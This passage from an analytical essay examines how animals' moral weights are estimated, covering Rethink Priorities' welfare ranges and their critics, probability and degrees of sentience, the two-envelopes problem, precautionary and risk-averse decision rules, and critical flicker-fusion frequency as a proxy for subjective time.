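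Others suspect the results are inflated anyway, because the review found very little evidence that animals lack traits, including some that most animals surely do lack. Rethink Priorities accepts that this might justify a discount of 25% to 50%, but not 90%, because researchers keep finding abilities they didn't expect. The objection is weaker than it looks because the first edition already scored unstudied traits as absent, so the figures would be too high for this reason only if some of the "yes" verdicts were wrong.

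The more serious problem is that the verdicts cover only whether an animal has a trait, not how much of it. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, points out that shrimp and bonobos both count as social, though bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Rethink Priorities agrees that if reversal learning turned out to have ten levels and shrimp reached only the second, its estimates could change significantly. It defends yes-or-no scoring by arguing that there is no neutral way to say how much more parental care a human provides than a chicken, and that any attempt would probably favour humans.

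But giving a shrimp the same credit as a human for a trait that both have can also bias the comparison. It favours the simpler animal whenever the trait comes in degrees and the degree affects how much the animal can feel. Yes-or-no scoring loses nothing if the degree has no such effect, but nobody knows which traits that is true of.

Brobin also argues that the result depends on how many traits are on the list. If the list had 5,000 traits instead of 48, most of the added ones would be narrow abilities that cleverer animals are more likely to have. Suppose a bee has 24 of the 48 traits but only 5% of the 4,952 new ones. Its additive score would fall from 0.5 to about 0.05, although we would have learned nothing about how much bees can feel.

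### The weights on the models

Grilo says the book justifies the 30%, 10% and 60% weights in about one line. He considers them nearly arbitrary, and thinks that spreading weight over several models gives no protection if nobody knows which of them is any good. He imagines asking seven-year-olds for the exponent that describes how gravity weakens with distance. The right answer is −2, but if 60% choose −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200, the weighted average is an absurd −45.2. It would be more sensible to conclude that the children don't know.

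Fischer answers that the results don't depend much on the weights, since giving a 20% weight to the idea that animals have no welfare range at all would lower the estimates by only a fifth. That is correct, but it follows from the team's use of an ordinary average, in which a model that gives almost zero can't lower the result by more than its share of the weight. Neuron counts would need about 91% of the weight to cut a chicken's mean range to a tenth of its current value.

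Grilo prefers a geometric mean, which a very low figure pulls down much further. He multiplies Rethink Priorities' median by the animal's neuron count as a fraction of a human's, and takes the square root. This reduces the welfare range of pigs from 0.515 to 0.051, of chickens from 0.332 to 0.029, and of shrimp from 0.031 to 0.00017. The shrimp's range becomes about 180 times smaller, even though the inputs are the same kinds of evidence.

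An ordinary average is the right choice if each model might be true and we want the expected value. A geometric mean makes sense if we think the models are all inaccurate measures of the same thing, with errors that scale the true value up or down. Fischer's reply therefore shows that the estimates hold up under different weights, but not under different ways of averaging.

### Bees above salmon

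The first edition's median welfare range is 0.071 for bees and 0.056 for salmon. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have wider welfare ranges than salmon, but it did not adjust the estimates. Its reasons are that people may be biased towards vertebrates, bees are impressive, the two animals' ranges overlap almost completely, and any correction would have been arbitrary.

Duffy's figures suggest that the result is weak evidence of how intensely either animal feels. The means are 0.148 for bees and 0.136 for salmon, a gap of 9%, compared with 27% between the medians. Part of the remaining gap comes from the discount for doubts about sentience. The team had no earlier estimate of the probability that salmon are sentient, so it started from the figure for crabs, though few people who know about fish would choose crabs as the closest match for salmon. The resulting median probability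 was 33% for salmon, compared with 42% for bees.

Rethink Priorities suspects that carp and salmon also score below pigs and chickens largely because researchers have studied fish less. If so, the low scores are a reason to distrust the figures for fish rather than to raise our estimates of how much bees feel.

### Toy models and the starting assumption

In a June 2026 critique, Brobin adds that neuron counts are a doubtful input, that research on comparing species is very new, and that other experts might have chosen different models, traits and probabilities of sentience. He concludes that we should have very little confidence in the figures, even if they are the best available. He describes the book's three models, but most of his points apply equally to the first edition.

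Fischer replied the next day that he agreed with all of these limitations. He noted that filling in unstudied traits would raise the figures for fish and flies, while grading the traits would lower them. He went further than Brobin, calling the estimates "toy models" that nobody should rely on in isolation. He thought they were reasonable only when combined with a general argument that differences between species are probably small if hedonism is true, and with a rule that, under uncertainty, we should avoid assuming any difference we can't justify.

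Rethink Priorities argues that human abilities evolved from simpler ones that many animals share, and that most of what sets us apart gives us a greater variety of feelings rather than more intense ones. It thinks that under hedonism, intensity matters but variety probably doesn't. If the animals are sentient and hedonism is true, it is 65% confident that the welfare ranges of the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of a human's, and 60% confident that the invertebrates' welfare ranges are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates'.

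Fischer's answer is candid, but it weakens the figures as evidence. If the models are credible only to people who already expect small differences, the small differences they produce shouldn't persuade anyone else. The models can help people who share that expectation rank species consistently and see which traits are worth studying.

The disagreement is then about where to start. A commenter on Laing's earlier essay argued that someone with no information should treat all individuals as equal, and another replied that it would be better to start with equal weight for every cell, atom or neuron. The first approach puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks a shrimp feels less than a human, while the second puts it on anyone who thinks a shrimp has more than a millionth of a human's weight. To apply the rule Fischer describes, which is to avoid differences we can't justify, we first have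 to decide whether to compare animals or neurons. Shriver's arguments against neuron counts are a reason to prefer starting with individuals, though they don't show that treating individuals as equal is correct.

Laing wants a separate team, including some people who doubt that animals matter much, to repeat the project from scratch. He observes that animal welfare campaigners led the original, and that its scoring made very small weights unlikely. Fischer would rather have a single group of researchers with varied views, and says that lack of money is the main obstacle to further work. He also regrets the project's name. The project estimated how intense animals' feelings can be, which is a moral weight only if we accept hedonism, unitarianism and several other disputed assumptions.

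### Below the insects

The project published no welfare range for roundworms. Duffy's report gives *C. elegans* a median probability of sentience of 0.004, which we can't compare with the welfare range of 0.026 from Grilo's fitted curve.

The team had, however, collected information about the traits of nematodes, plants and microorganisms, and had run two of the nine models on them. Grilo found these results in a spreadsheet. To get a lower limit, he assumed that the other seven models would have given zero. For nematodes, the two models gave 0.0456 and 0.389, and dividing their sum by nine gives a range of 0.048 if nematodes are sentient. Multiplying this by the 6.8% mean probability of sentience in Duffy's report gives 0.0033. The same method gives about 0.00004 for a bacterium, though Grilo had to guess its probability of sentience.

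The total welfare range of about 10²¹ nematodes comes to 400 million times humanity's, and that of 10³⁰ bacteria to nearly 5 quadrillion times. Grilo thinks the true welfare ranges are much smaller, and he takes the calculation as a sign that the method can hardly produce a very small number. One of the two models counts 37 equally important traits. If an organism is rated "likely no" for just one of them and has none of the others, it still has a 12.5% chance of having 1/37 of the human score, which gives it a range of about 0.003. A roundworm's range based on neuron count is a million times smaller.

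In the same spreadsheet, nematodes score higher than farmed shrimp on these two models, assuming both animals are sentient. This may be because *C. elegans* is among the most studied animals in biology, while few researchers have tested shrimp for these traits. If so, the bias towards well-studied species is strong enough to rank an animal with 302 neurons above one with perhaps 80,000.

Fischer replied that the models imply nothing about nematodes or bacteria, because the team never meant them to apply there. The project was meant to inform choices people face, such as whether to help hens or carp. He would not use it where the probability of sentience is extremely low, though he admitted he had no precise cut-off. Duffy has said that Fischer thought of adult insects as the edge cases, and included silkworms to see what results the models would give, not because he thought the models should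 apply to larvae.

Limiting a model to the cases it was built for is reasonable, but we usually trust a model within its limits because someone has checked its results there, and nobody can check a welfare range for a bee or a hen. An implausible result just outside the limits is one of the few tests available, so it should lower our confidence in the figures for insects at least somewhat. The boundary is also hard to place. In Duffy's report, the mean probability of sentience is 8.2% for silkworms and 6.8% for *C. elegans*, so a cut-off between them would rest on a small difference, although the medians, 3.9% and 0.4%, are much further apart.

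Stopping at adult insects wouldn't avoid enormous totals either. Grilo repeated his calculations with a weight of zero for any animal with fewer neurons than every animal in the book, and set the other weights with a curve fitted to the book's figures. Soil ants and termites still get a weight above zero because, by his count, they have more neurons than shrimp. He estimates that a campaign to free hens from cages would still affect these ants and termites about 20 times as much as it affects the hens.

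## Probability of sentience and intensity of experience

Rethink Priorities' median of 0.013 for black soldier flies reflects both the possibility that a fly feels nothing and the possibility that it feels much less intensely than a person does. The median alone doesn't show how much each possibility lowers the estimate.

Suppose a beetle has a 1% chance of being sentient and, if it is, has the same welfare range as a human. Also suppose a snail is certainly sentient but has only 0.01 of the human range. Both have an expected weight of 0.01. Sparing 1,000 snails a burn does as much good as sparing ten people an equally serious one. Sparing 1,000 beetles has a 1% chance of doing as much good as sparing 1,000 people and a 99% chance of achieving nothing. Helping more beetles doesn't improve those odds, since presumably either all normal beetles are sentient or none are.

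The beetle and the snail also call for different research. Suppose we can help either the 1,000 beetles or 20 people. Helping the people has the higher expected value. But a perfect test for sentience would let us switch to the beetles in the 1% of cases where they can feel, which raises the expected benefit from 20 to 29.8. The test would be useless for the snail, because we already know that it can feel. We would instead need a way to measure how intensely it feels, which is much harder to find.

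Evidence of consciousness is also not quite evidence of sentience. In *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, Weir mentions Ginsburg and Jablonka's speculation that animals such as jellyfish might have only a meaningless "white-noise sensation". Such a jellyfish would have experiences, but none would feel good or bad, so its welfare range would be zero.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Having few neurons might make an animal less likely to feel anything, and might also make its feelings fainter if it has any, so a low neuron count can legitimately lower both factors. But it is a mistake to let doubts about sentience affect the welfare range too, as happens when someone discounts Grilo's fitted weights a second time.

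Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a fly has too few neurons to feel anything, a 25% chance that it has a range of 0.01 and a 25% chance that it has a range of 0.19. If the fly is sentient, its average range is 0.1, so its expected weight is 0.05. Someone who averages over all three possibilities also gets 0.05. If they treat that as the fly's range and multiply it by the 50% chance of sentience, they get 0.025, which counts the possibility of no sentience twice.

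The same mistake can be harder to notice. To estimate a fly's welfare range, we have to assume that 139,000 neurons are enough for feeling. That assumption rules out every theory on which feeling takes millions of neurons. If those theories were part of our reason for expecting a fly's feelings to be faint, we should now expect its feelings to be somewhat stronger.

Gaps in research can also lower both the probability of sentience and the welfare range. The welfare ranges count unstudied traits as absent, and Rethink Priorities also treats missing data as evidence against sentience. If the gaps halve each factor, the animal's weight falls to a quarter, which strengthens the bias towards well-studied species.

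### How low the probability can go

Rethink Priorities estimated the probability that each species is sentient by extending and updating its earlier table of evidence about invertebrate sentience, then combining the results. Because consciousness is so poorly understood, the organization sees no good argument for putting that probability below 30% for normal adult pigs, chickens, carp and salmon, or below 1% for normal adults of the invertebrate species it studied.

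Rethink Priorities expects scepticism about sentience to reduce its estimates only modestly. That is fair for pigs, whose weight stays at least 30% of what it would be if they were certainly sentient. It is less convincing for bees, because Duffy's median probability that they are sentient is 42%, and lowering it to the 1% minimum makes a bee's weight 42 times smaller.

The minimum probabilities of sentience depend on how confident anyone can be in a theory of consciousness. Weir describes scientists' views ranging from that of the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, who attributes sentience only to animals with brain mechanisms distinctive of primates, to that of the psychologist Arthur Reber, who argues that even bacteria may be sentient. Someone who is 90% sure that Rolls is right can't give pigs more than a 10% chance of being sentient. Such wide disagreement among experts is a reasonable argument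 against being that sure, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be 30% instead of 20%.

Neither minimum covers roundworms. Duffy's median probability of sentience for them is 0.4%, below the 1% minimum set for the other invertebrates, but her mean is 6.8%, above that minimum.

### Whether sentience comes in degrees

A probability of sentience makes sense only if an animal either is sentient or isn't. In *Drawing the boundaries of animal sentience*, Veit and Huebner (2020) reject the assumption that there is a clear line between sentient and non-sentient animals.

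In *Where Does Sentience Begin?*, Veit (2026) uses a letter that Descartes wrote in 1646 to illustrate the problem. Descartes considered three possibilities, namely that no animals other than humans are sentient, that some are, or that all are, to a degree that depends on their biological complexity. He rejected the third because it would include oysters and sponges. He rejected the second because any choice of how much complexity is enough would be arbitrary. He therefore concluded that only humans are sentient. Few people now accept his conclusion, but his objection to the second option is still a problem for anyone who wants to draw a line between, say, insects and worms.

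Veit (2022) suggests that sentience varies in richness across the animal kingdom and is unlikely to be simply present or absent. He distinguishes this from the more common idea of a grey area, where we are unsure which animals are sentient. If he is right, a worm might be slightly sentient, and asking how likely it is to be sentient would be like asking how likely a man is to be tall when we already know his height.

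One reply is that experiences vary in richness, but an animal either has some experience or has none. On this view, a worm that feels only the slightest discomfort is fully sentient but has a tiny welfare range. People who think sentience comes in degrees can answer that nervous systems evolved gradually, so it is hard to believe that an animal with feelings ever had parents with none. But gradual changes can have sudden effects, as when cooling water freezes, so gradual evolution doesn't settle whether sentience comes in degrees.

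Someone who accepts degrees of sentience can still calculate a moral weight, but has to avoid another kind of double counting. If a worm has a range of 0.01 because it is 1% sentient, multiplying its range by its degree of sentience gives 0.0001, a hundred times too low.

### The two-envelopes problem

Even people who agree on the possible weights and their probabilities can get opposite answers, depending on which animal they use as the unit. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a mouse counts as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts a hundredth as much.

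| | If they count equally | If a mouse counts 1/100 as much | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a mouse, with a human set at 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
| Value of a human, with a mouse set at 1 | 1 | 100 | 50.5 |

Now suppose we can help either ten mice or one human. In human units, the mice are worth 5.05 and the human 1, so we should help the mice. In mouse units, the mice are worth 10 and the human 50.5, so we should help the human.

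The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which holds twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope you pick, the other seems equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much, for an average of 1.25 times as much. Switching therefore always seems worthwhile, which can't be right.

Tomasik's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, on Reducing Suffering, compares helping two elephants with helping one human. It uses an outdated estimate that an elephant has about a quarter as many neurons as a human. Helping the elephants is twice as good as helping the human if all animals count equally, and half as good if moral weight is proportional to neuron count. If both views are equally likely, each choice looks 1.25 times as good as the other in expectation.

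Tomasik thinks we can solve the problem when our uncertainty is about facts. Suppose we have decided that pleasure consists of neurons firing in certain parts of the brain, and we know how much of this firing occurs in a human but not in an elephant. We can then average the possible amounts for the elephants. But if we are unsure whether brain size should matter morally, we are comparing two moral theories, and a theory's numbers have meaning only relative to other numbers in the same theory. Multiplying all the numbers in the neuron theory by 1,000 doesn't change what we should do under that theory, but it changes the averages across the two theories to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants, and no fact determines which multiplier is correct. Tomasik would instead imagine a parliament in which supporters of each theory bargain and divide resources between their preferred projects.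 This could mean spending some resources on worms without agreeing on their moral weight.

Michael St. Jules was once similarly sceptical, but in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* he argues that we should keep the human value fixed. We know how bad pain is from our own experience, and learning that we have 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion wouldn't make a headache any better or worse. We don't know how much of the same thing happens in a chicken, which is a question of fact. He adds that a chicken might feel nothing, so if we used the chicken as the unit, we might be dividing by zero, and the expected value of a human would be infinite or undefined.

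Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, gives a similar defence of Rethink Priorities' estimates. The project assumes hedonism and always sets the human range at 1, so its models differ only in which traits count as signs of strong feelings. As Shiller acknowledges, this defence assumes there is a fact about how strongly a chicken feels, beyond the traits we can observe. It also fails if someone gives neurons moral importance apart from their effect on feeling.

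A reader of Shiller's essay asked why a sentient alien should accept the human as the unit. If a human and an alien each use their own pain as the unit, and each thinks the other's pain is equally likely to be half as bad or twice as bad, each will conclude that the other's pain matters more. St. Jules accepts that his approach could produce disagreements nobody can resolve, but he considers them no worse than other moral disagreements.

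He also admits that the problem can arise within one person. If we think an unpleasant feeling is equally likely to matter half or twice as much as a frustrated desire, each seems to matter more when we use the other as the unit. He proposes calculating separately with each human unit, then using something like Tomasik's parliament to choose between the results. Keeping human pain fixed therefore works well for a convinced hedonist, but only partly for someone unsure what welfare is.

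### Precautions without weights

We could also decide how to treat an animal without assigning it a moral weight. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is good enough to identify welfare risks and design precautions. His candidates include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects. In his view, whether we take precautions should depend on signs of sentience, not brain size.

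Once an animal is a candidate, Birch thinks it is negligent not to consider precautions. A citizens' panel could choose them by asking whether each one is acceptable in principle, would reduce the risk enough, goes no further than reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how we treat other risks. Birch suggests, for example, that a ban on boiling crabs alive without stunning them first would be proportionate. Shriver, in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, also recommends precaution as the grounds for basic protections.

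Birch classes nematodes as an "investigation priority", meaning the evidence isn't yet good enough to make them sentience candidates but further research might change that. *The conscious nematode* argues that there is already substantial evidence. Nematodes have cells that detect damage and brain regions that combine information. They also respond to painkillers and learn associations in sophisticated ways. Birch, however, sees no reason to think that *C. elegans* acts on anything except what it is currently sensing. Under his framework, worms should be studied for now, and a company that wanted to farm them would need a licence and have to follow a code of good practice.

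Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, object that we can't decide which mistake to avoid just by being cautious. They imagine a runaway trolley that will destroy a colony of ten million ants unless we divert it, killing a neighbour. We could call it cautious to save the ants, in case they suffer, or to save the neighbour until we have better evidence about ants. Birch's framework works best when a precaution requires little sacrifice, as with stunning crabs. When it requires a large sacrifice, a panel can't judge whether it is proportionate without at least a rough idea of how much the animals matter.

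### Attitudes to risk

In a 2026 commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between kinds of risk aversion, because they can support different policies. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck had already compared several kinds, and she returned to the problem with Fischer in *Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (2024).

In *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, Clatterbuck imagines a choice between raising the welfare of 100 million shrimp from −0.01 to 0 and raising that of 1,000 people from 10 to 50. If shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient, the expected welfare gains are 100,000 for the shrimp and 40,000 for the people.

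Some people most want to avoid the worst outcome, which here is that the shrimp are suffering and we don't help them. Clatterbuck models this attitude by squaring the probability of the better outcome. The 90% chance that shrimp feel nothing becomes 81%, so we act as if they had a 19% chance of sentience, and the gain from helping them rises to 190,000. Others most want to avoid achieving nothing. For them, she squares the probability that the action helps. The 10% chance of sentience becomes 1%, the gain from helping the shrimp falls to 10,000, and helping the people ranks higher.

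The table applies both rules to the beetles and snails and to a million roundworms. For illustration, it uses Duffy's mean probability of sentience, 6.8%, and her median range, 0.004, for the worms. Each number in the table is how many people we would have to spare an equally serious burn to do as much good as sparing the animals.

| | 1,000 beetles | 1,000 snails | A million worms |
|---|---|---|---|
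| Expected value | 10 | 10 | 272 |
| Avoiding the worst outcome | 19.9 | 10 | 526 |
| Avoiding achieving nothing | 0.1 | 10 | 18 |

If we could help 100 people instead of the worms, the first two rules would still favour the worms and the third would favour the people. The snails' value never changes, because we are sure that helping them does some good. If a worm's range were proportional to its neuron count, all three rules would favour the people, since even a million sentient worms would be worth less than a hundredth of a person.

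Critics of the third rule say that people who follow it care about making a difference themselves, when what matters is how well things go. Clatterbuck replies that we might reasonably want our choice to improve as many possible futures as it can, even if that means giving up some expected value. The rule doesn't always favour people. In another of her examples, helping a million chickens beats helping 1,000 people under all three rules, because the chickens are numerous and very likely to be sentient.

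A donor who follows the third rule might also spread money across several species whose sentience is doubtful. If five species each have a 10% chance of being sentient and the chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one is sentient. Clatterbuck gives 50%, which is the sum of the five chances. But if the species all inherited sentience from a common ancestor, or all lack it, spreading the money hardly helps.

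Other people are averse to ambiguity, meaning they avoid bets whose odds they don't know. They might bet on a coin that has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses but refuse the same bet on a coin they have never seen tossed. The odds that worms are sentient are also unclear, as the gap between Duffy's 0.4% and 6.8% suggests. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) argues that aversion to either risk or ambiguity can be a good reason to divide donations between charities. According to Clatterbuck, someone who is averse to ambiguity should either help people or pay for research into whether small invertebrates are sentient. A useful experiment would test whether worms can weigh food they sense now against a danger they only remember.

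## Subjective time, flicker fusion and simulation speed

Some animals may experience more subjective time than others in the same number of seconds. If we compare a snail's burn with a person's only by how likely each is to feel it and how intensely, we assume that ten seconds feel equally long to both.

Suppose a person and a songbird each have a pain of intensity 5 for 60 seconds, and the bird has twice as much experience per second. The person's pain totals 5 × 60 = 300 units and the bird's totals 5 × 120 = 600, although the bird's pain is never more intense. Rethink Priorities' *The Subjective Experience of Time* concludes that, other things being equal, animals like songbirds and honeybees probably suffer more per minute than animals with slower experience.

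An animal with faster experience would see the world roughly as we see a slow-motion film. Researchers can't observe an animal's experience directly, so they use a proxy, the critical flicker-fusion frequency (CFF), which is the rate above which the animal sees a flashing light as steady.

### Measuring flicker fusion

One way to find an animal's CFF is to train it to tell a flickering lamp from a steady one. Boström, Dimitrova and colleagues (2016), in *Ultra-Rapid Vision in Birds*, did this with eight pied flycatchers, rewarding each right choice with a mealworm. They raised the flicker rate as long as a bird chose correctly four times out of five, then narrowed down its limit in steps as small as 1 hertz (one flash per second). The average limit was 138 hertz and the highest was 146. A bird that was guessing would pass a step about 19% of the time, so luck may have raised some results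 slightly.

The other method is the electroretinogram, which records the eye's electrical response to a flashing lamp. The CFF is then the flash rate at which the response stops following the flashes. *Potential Biological and Ecological Effects of Flickering Artificial Light* (Inger, Bennie and colleagues, 2014) collects 93 measurements, 74 of them made this way. The table combines these figures with those from Boström's team and from *Metabolic rate and body size are linked with perception of temporal information* (Healy, McNally and colleagues, 2013).

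| Animal | Method | CFF in hertz | As a multiple of the human CFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown rat | Electroretinogram | 25–39 | 0.4–0.65 |
| Great horned owl | Electroretinogram | 40–45 | 0.7–0.75 |
| Human | Behaviour | 60 | 1 |
| Chicken | Behaviour | 63.5–105 | 1.1–1.75 |
| Fruit fly (*Drosophila hydei*) | Electroretinogram | 80 | 1.3 |
| Golden-mantled ground squirrel | Electroretinogram | 108–120 | 1.8–2 |
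| Pied flycatcher | Behaviour | 138 | 2.3 |
| Honeybee | Behaviour | 200 | 3.3 |
| Honeybee | Electroretinogram | 240 | 4 |
| Blowfly | Electroretinogram | 240 | 4 |

If subjective rate were proportional to CFF, a minute of pain would feel as long to a bee as three minutes and 20 seconds would to a person, based on the behavioural figure. To a rat, it would feel as long as 25 to 39 seconds would to a person.

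Comparing an insect's electroretinogram with a human's behaviour may exaggerate the difference between the species, because the eye can respond to flicker that the animal doesn't notice. Inger and colleagues list cases in which light flickering at 76 to 162 hertz affected the human retina, although the people saw no flicker. Neither their analysis nor Healy's found a significant difference between the two methods across species, but the gap can be large for a single species. Pigeons score 77 hertz by behaviour and 100 or 143 hertz by electroretinogram.

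The human figure is also uncertain. *Critical flicker fusion frequency*, a review of the measure's pitfalls, cites studies with human ranges as different as 10 to 60 and 50 to 90 hertz, and gives 35 to 40 as typical for normal adults. With a human CFF of 40, the bee's behavioural multiple rises from 3.3 to 5, and with 90 it falls to 2.2, but comparisons between nonhuman animals don't change.

The most extreme CFF values are hard to take seriously as measures of experience. *A flashing light may not be that flashy* (Lafitte, Sordello and colleagues, 2022) reports a CFF of 0.57 hertz for a land snail, which would make a minute of its pain equivalent to about half a second of a person's. The highest value, between 300 and 500 hertz, came from a beetle's pit organ rather than its eyes, and the researchers who measured it acknowledged that it was not accurate.

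### Body size, metabolism and light

Healy and colleagues expected small animals with fast metabolisms to have high CFFs, because fast vision uses a lot of energy and is of little use to an animal that can't react quickly. They tested this on 34 vertebrate species, including mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, sharks and bony fish. Other things being equal, CFF was about 2 hertz lower for each extra 10 kilograms of body mass and about 13 hertz higher for each tenfold increase in metabolic rate per gram. It was 41 hertz lower in species that live in dim light. Together, the three factors explained 79% of the variation in CFF.

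Light therefore matters a great deal. For an animal with a rat's size and metabolism, the model predicts a CFF of about 49 hertz if it is active at night and about 90 if by day. A rat's low CFF may reflect eyes that gather light slowly to see in the dark, rather than a slow mind. Other habits matter too. The model predicts 95 hertz for a pied flycatcher, but the birds averaged 138, perhaps because they catch insects in flight.

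Lafitte and colleagues gathered 200 values for 156 species. They confirmed the effect of light but found no significant effect of body size. For the size test, they sorted animals into five classes and left out insects and crustaceans, so they may have missed a relationship that Healy found using exact body masses. They also found that more rigorous studies reported higher CFFs. These studies more often tested several levels of brightness, which makes them more likely to find an animal's maximum. Since 133 of the species had been studied only once, some animals may seem slow just because nobody has tested them well.

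Healy's data cover only how fast a light can flash before it looks steady, but Scientific American's *Small Animals Live in a Slow-Motion World* reported the result as evidence that body mass and metabolic rate determine how animals perceive time.

### Differences between people

People also differ in CFF. For *The speed of sight* (2024), Haarlem, O'Connell and colleagues tested 88 people aged 18 to 35 with a flashing light in a dark box. In the most careful of their three tests, CFF ranged from 34 to 61 hertz. When 49 of the participants repeated the tests on different days, differences between people accounted for about 80% of the variation, so a person's CFF is fairly stable.

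If subjective rate were proportional to CFF, the person with the highest CFF would suffer about 1.8 times as much in a minute of equally intense pain as the person with the lowest. Few of us would give one patient's pain that much more weight because of a flicker test. A defender of proportionality can say that differences in CFF between people come from their eyes, while differences between species come from the whole brain, but this claim needs evidence.

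Asking people how long a minute feels wouldn't show whether some of them have more experience per second than others. Someone who has always had twice as much would have learned to call that amount "a second", and would estimate durations as accurately as anyone else. People could notice a difference only if their own rate changed during their lives.

### From the eye to the mind

Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?*, by Jason Schukraft, sets out the case for using CFF. Fast vision helps an animal only if it can act on the extra information. If acting on it takes conscious decisions, the rest of the animal's conscious processing has to be fast too. A ground squirrel that spots a predator must judge whether it has been seen, whether it can reach its burrow and which alarm call to give. More experience per second would give it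 more subjective time to decide.

There is some evidence that the senses run at related speeds. The shortest gap at which people can tell which of two signals came first is about the same for sight, hearing and touch. Songbirds have fast hearing as well as fast vision. But as far as Schukraft knew, nobody had compared the senses systematically across species.

The inference fails if the fast processing is unconscious. A tsetse fly has a CFF of about 145 hertz, but if its reactions are mostly fixed, it can benefit from quick vision without having any more time to think. People pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel the pain. Lafitte and colleagues cite an experiment in which colour flicker too fast for people to notice still influenced their attention.

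CFF can also change when subjective rate apparently does not. Dimming the lights while you watch a fly lowers your CFF and makes its path harder to follow, but its buzzing doesn't rise in pitch and your thoughts don't slow down. Schukraft responds by using only the maximum CFF, measured in the best light, because the pace of the brain might limit that maximum even if it doesn't set the CFF at every moment.

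Temperature raises a similar problem. Healy and colleagues note that swordfish warm their eyes, which raises their CFF. If the rest of the brain doesn't change to match, the fish sees moving prey more clearly but doesn't obviously feel more pain per second. *Walking bumblebees see faster* reports that visual speed changes with activity, but we wouldn't conclude from this that a bee's pain lasts longer when it walks.

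Close relatives can also have very different CFFs. Schukraft lists about 27 hertz for trout and 72 for salmon, which would make a minute of pain 2.7 times as long for the salmon. CFF is even harder to use for animals that rely on other senses. A bat that hunts by echo may process sounds very quickly but see flicker poorly. *C. elegans* has no eyes and therefore no CFF. Leaving its subjective rate at 1 is an assumption, even though it looks like no adjustment.

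Experiments on people give mixed results. In one that Schukraft describes, 20 volunteers fell 31 metres while trying to read digits on a rapidly flickering display. They judged their own fall to last 36% longer than other people's, but they became no better at reading the digits. Either CFF did not track a real slowing of subjective time, or the fall only seemed longer in retrospect. The volunteers knew they were safe, so the fall may also have been less frightening than a car crash.

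When people in another experiment prepared to reach for something, images seemed to last longer, flicker looked slower and they detected more letters in a rapid series. This shows that visual speed and perceived duration can change together, at least briefly and within one sense. It is better evidence for a link than the fall experiment, but it doesn't show that a bee with a lifelong CFF of 200 hertz has three times as much experience as we do.

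### Schukraft's credences

Schukraft estimated a 45% chance that people's subjective rate sometimes really changes. He thought it 90% likely that species also differ in their characteristic rates if this is true, and 55% likely if it isn't. The overall probability that species differ is therefore 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55, or about 71%. He gave a 55% chance that CFF roughly tracks these differences under ideal conditions, if they exist. The probability that species differ and CFF roughly tracks the differences under ideal conditions is then 0.71 × 0.55, or 39%, which he rounded to 40%.

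His ideal conditions were that the animals live in bright places, rely on vision and behave flexibly. Assuming that subjective rates differ, he put the chance that CFF tracks them under all conditions at only 1%. He also warned against putting CFF values into cost-effectiveness estimates without further thought, since subjective rate may not be proportional to CFF even if the two are related. For example, if subjective rate rose with the square root of CFF, the bee's multiple would fall from 3.3 to 1.8.

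Rethink Priorities later used both credences to make a discounted adjustment to its welfare ranges. In a simple version, a bee has a 39% chance of a rate of 3.3 and a 61% chance of a rate of 1, for an average of 1.9. A chicken with a CFF of 87 hertz gets about 1.2. The 39% already includes the 71%, so discounting by both would wrongly lower the bee's rate to about 1.65.

The adjustment can make an animal's pain count for more per second than a person's, for example if a model gives the species the full human welfare range and its CFF suggests a rate of subjective experience 1.2 times that of humans. The adjustment would tend to lower the weight of species that live in dim water, such as shrimp, but these species don't meet the conditions under which Schukraft thought CFF might be informative.

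Adjusting for CFF can raise the weight of very small animals relative to somewhat larger ones. By neuron count alone, 511 fruit flies have the same weight as one mouse. If a mouse's CFF is similar to a rat's and we take the figures at face value, a fly has between two and three times as much experience per second as a mouse, so 160 to 250 flies have the same weight as one mouse. This change is sizeable, but much smaller than the effect of choosing a different scaling exponent for neurons.

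In *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?*, Tomasik argues that a brain's total processing matters as well as how quickly its visual system passes on information. He suggests using some function of the brain's metabolic rate, which would partly reflect how often its neurons fire.

### Whether felt duration matters

All these adjustments assume that an experience should be weighted by how long it lasts for the one having it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) defend the principle that when the duration of an experience matters morally in its own right, its subjective duration is what counts. The idea is attractive because welfare is about how a life goes from the inside, and we don't experience clock time directly.

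Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and felt duration*, accepts that this is intuitive but argues that we know of no account of subjective duration that makes it plausible. One simple account is that subjective duration is how long an experience seems to last. In experiments, an unexpected picture in a repetitive series seems to last longer than the others, even when it doesn't. But if a patient mistakes one minute of pain for two, it isn't obvious that she has suffered twice as much.

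Subjective time might also be the number of separate moments into which perception divides a minute, which is the interpretation closest to CFF. A film shot at 48 frames per second records a football goal in finer detail than one shot at 24, but the goal doesn't take twice as long. Likewise, dividing a toothache into finer moments doesn't clearly add pain. Counting thoughts has a similar problem, since someone whose mind races during a toothache may be distracted from the pain.

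If Mogensen is right, a high CFF would be no reason to give an animal more weight, even if CFF perfectly tracked one of these quantities. *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* notes that flicker data support extra weight for birds and insects only if felt duration is what matters. Someone who thinks clock time matters instead can set the subjective rate at 1 for every animal. This removes a factor of three or four at most for bees, but the choice can matter far more for simulations.

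### Slow and fast simulations

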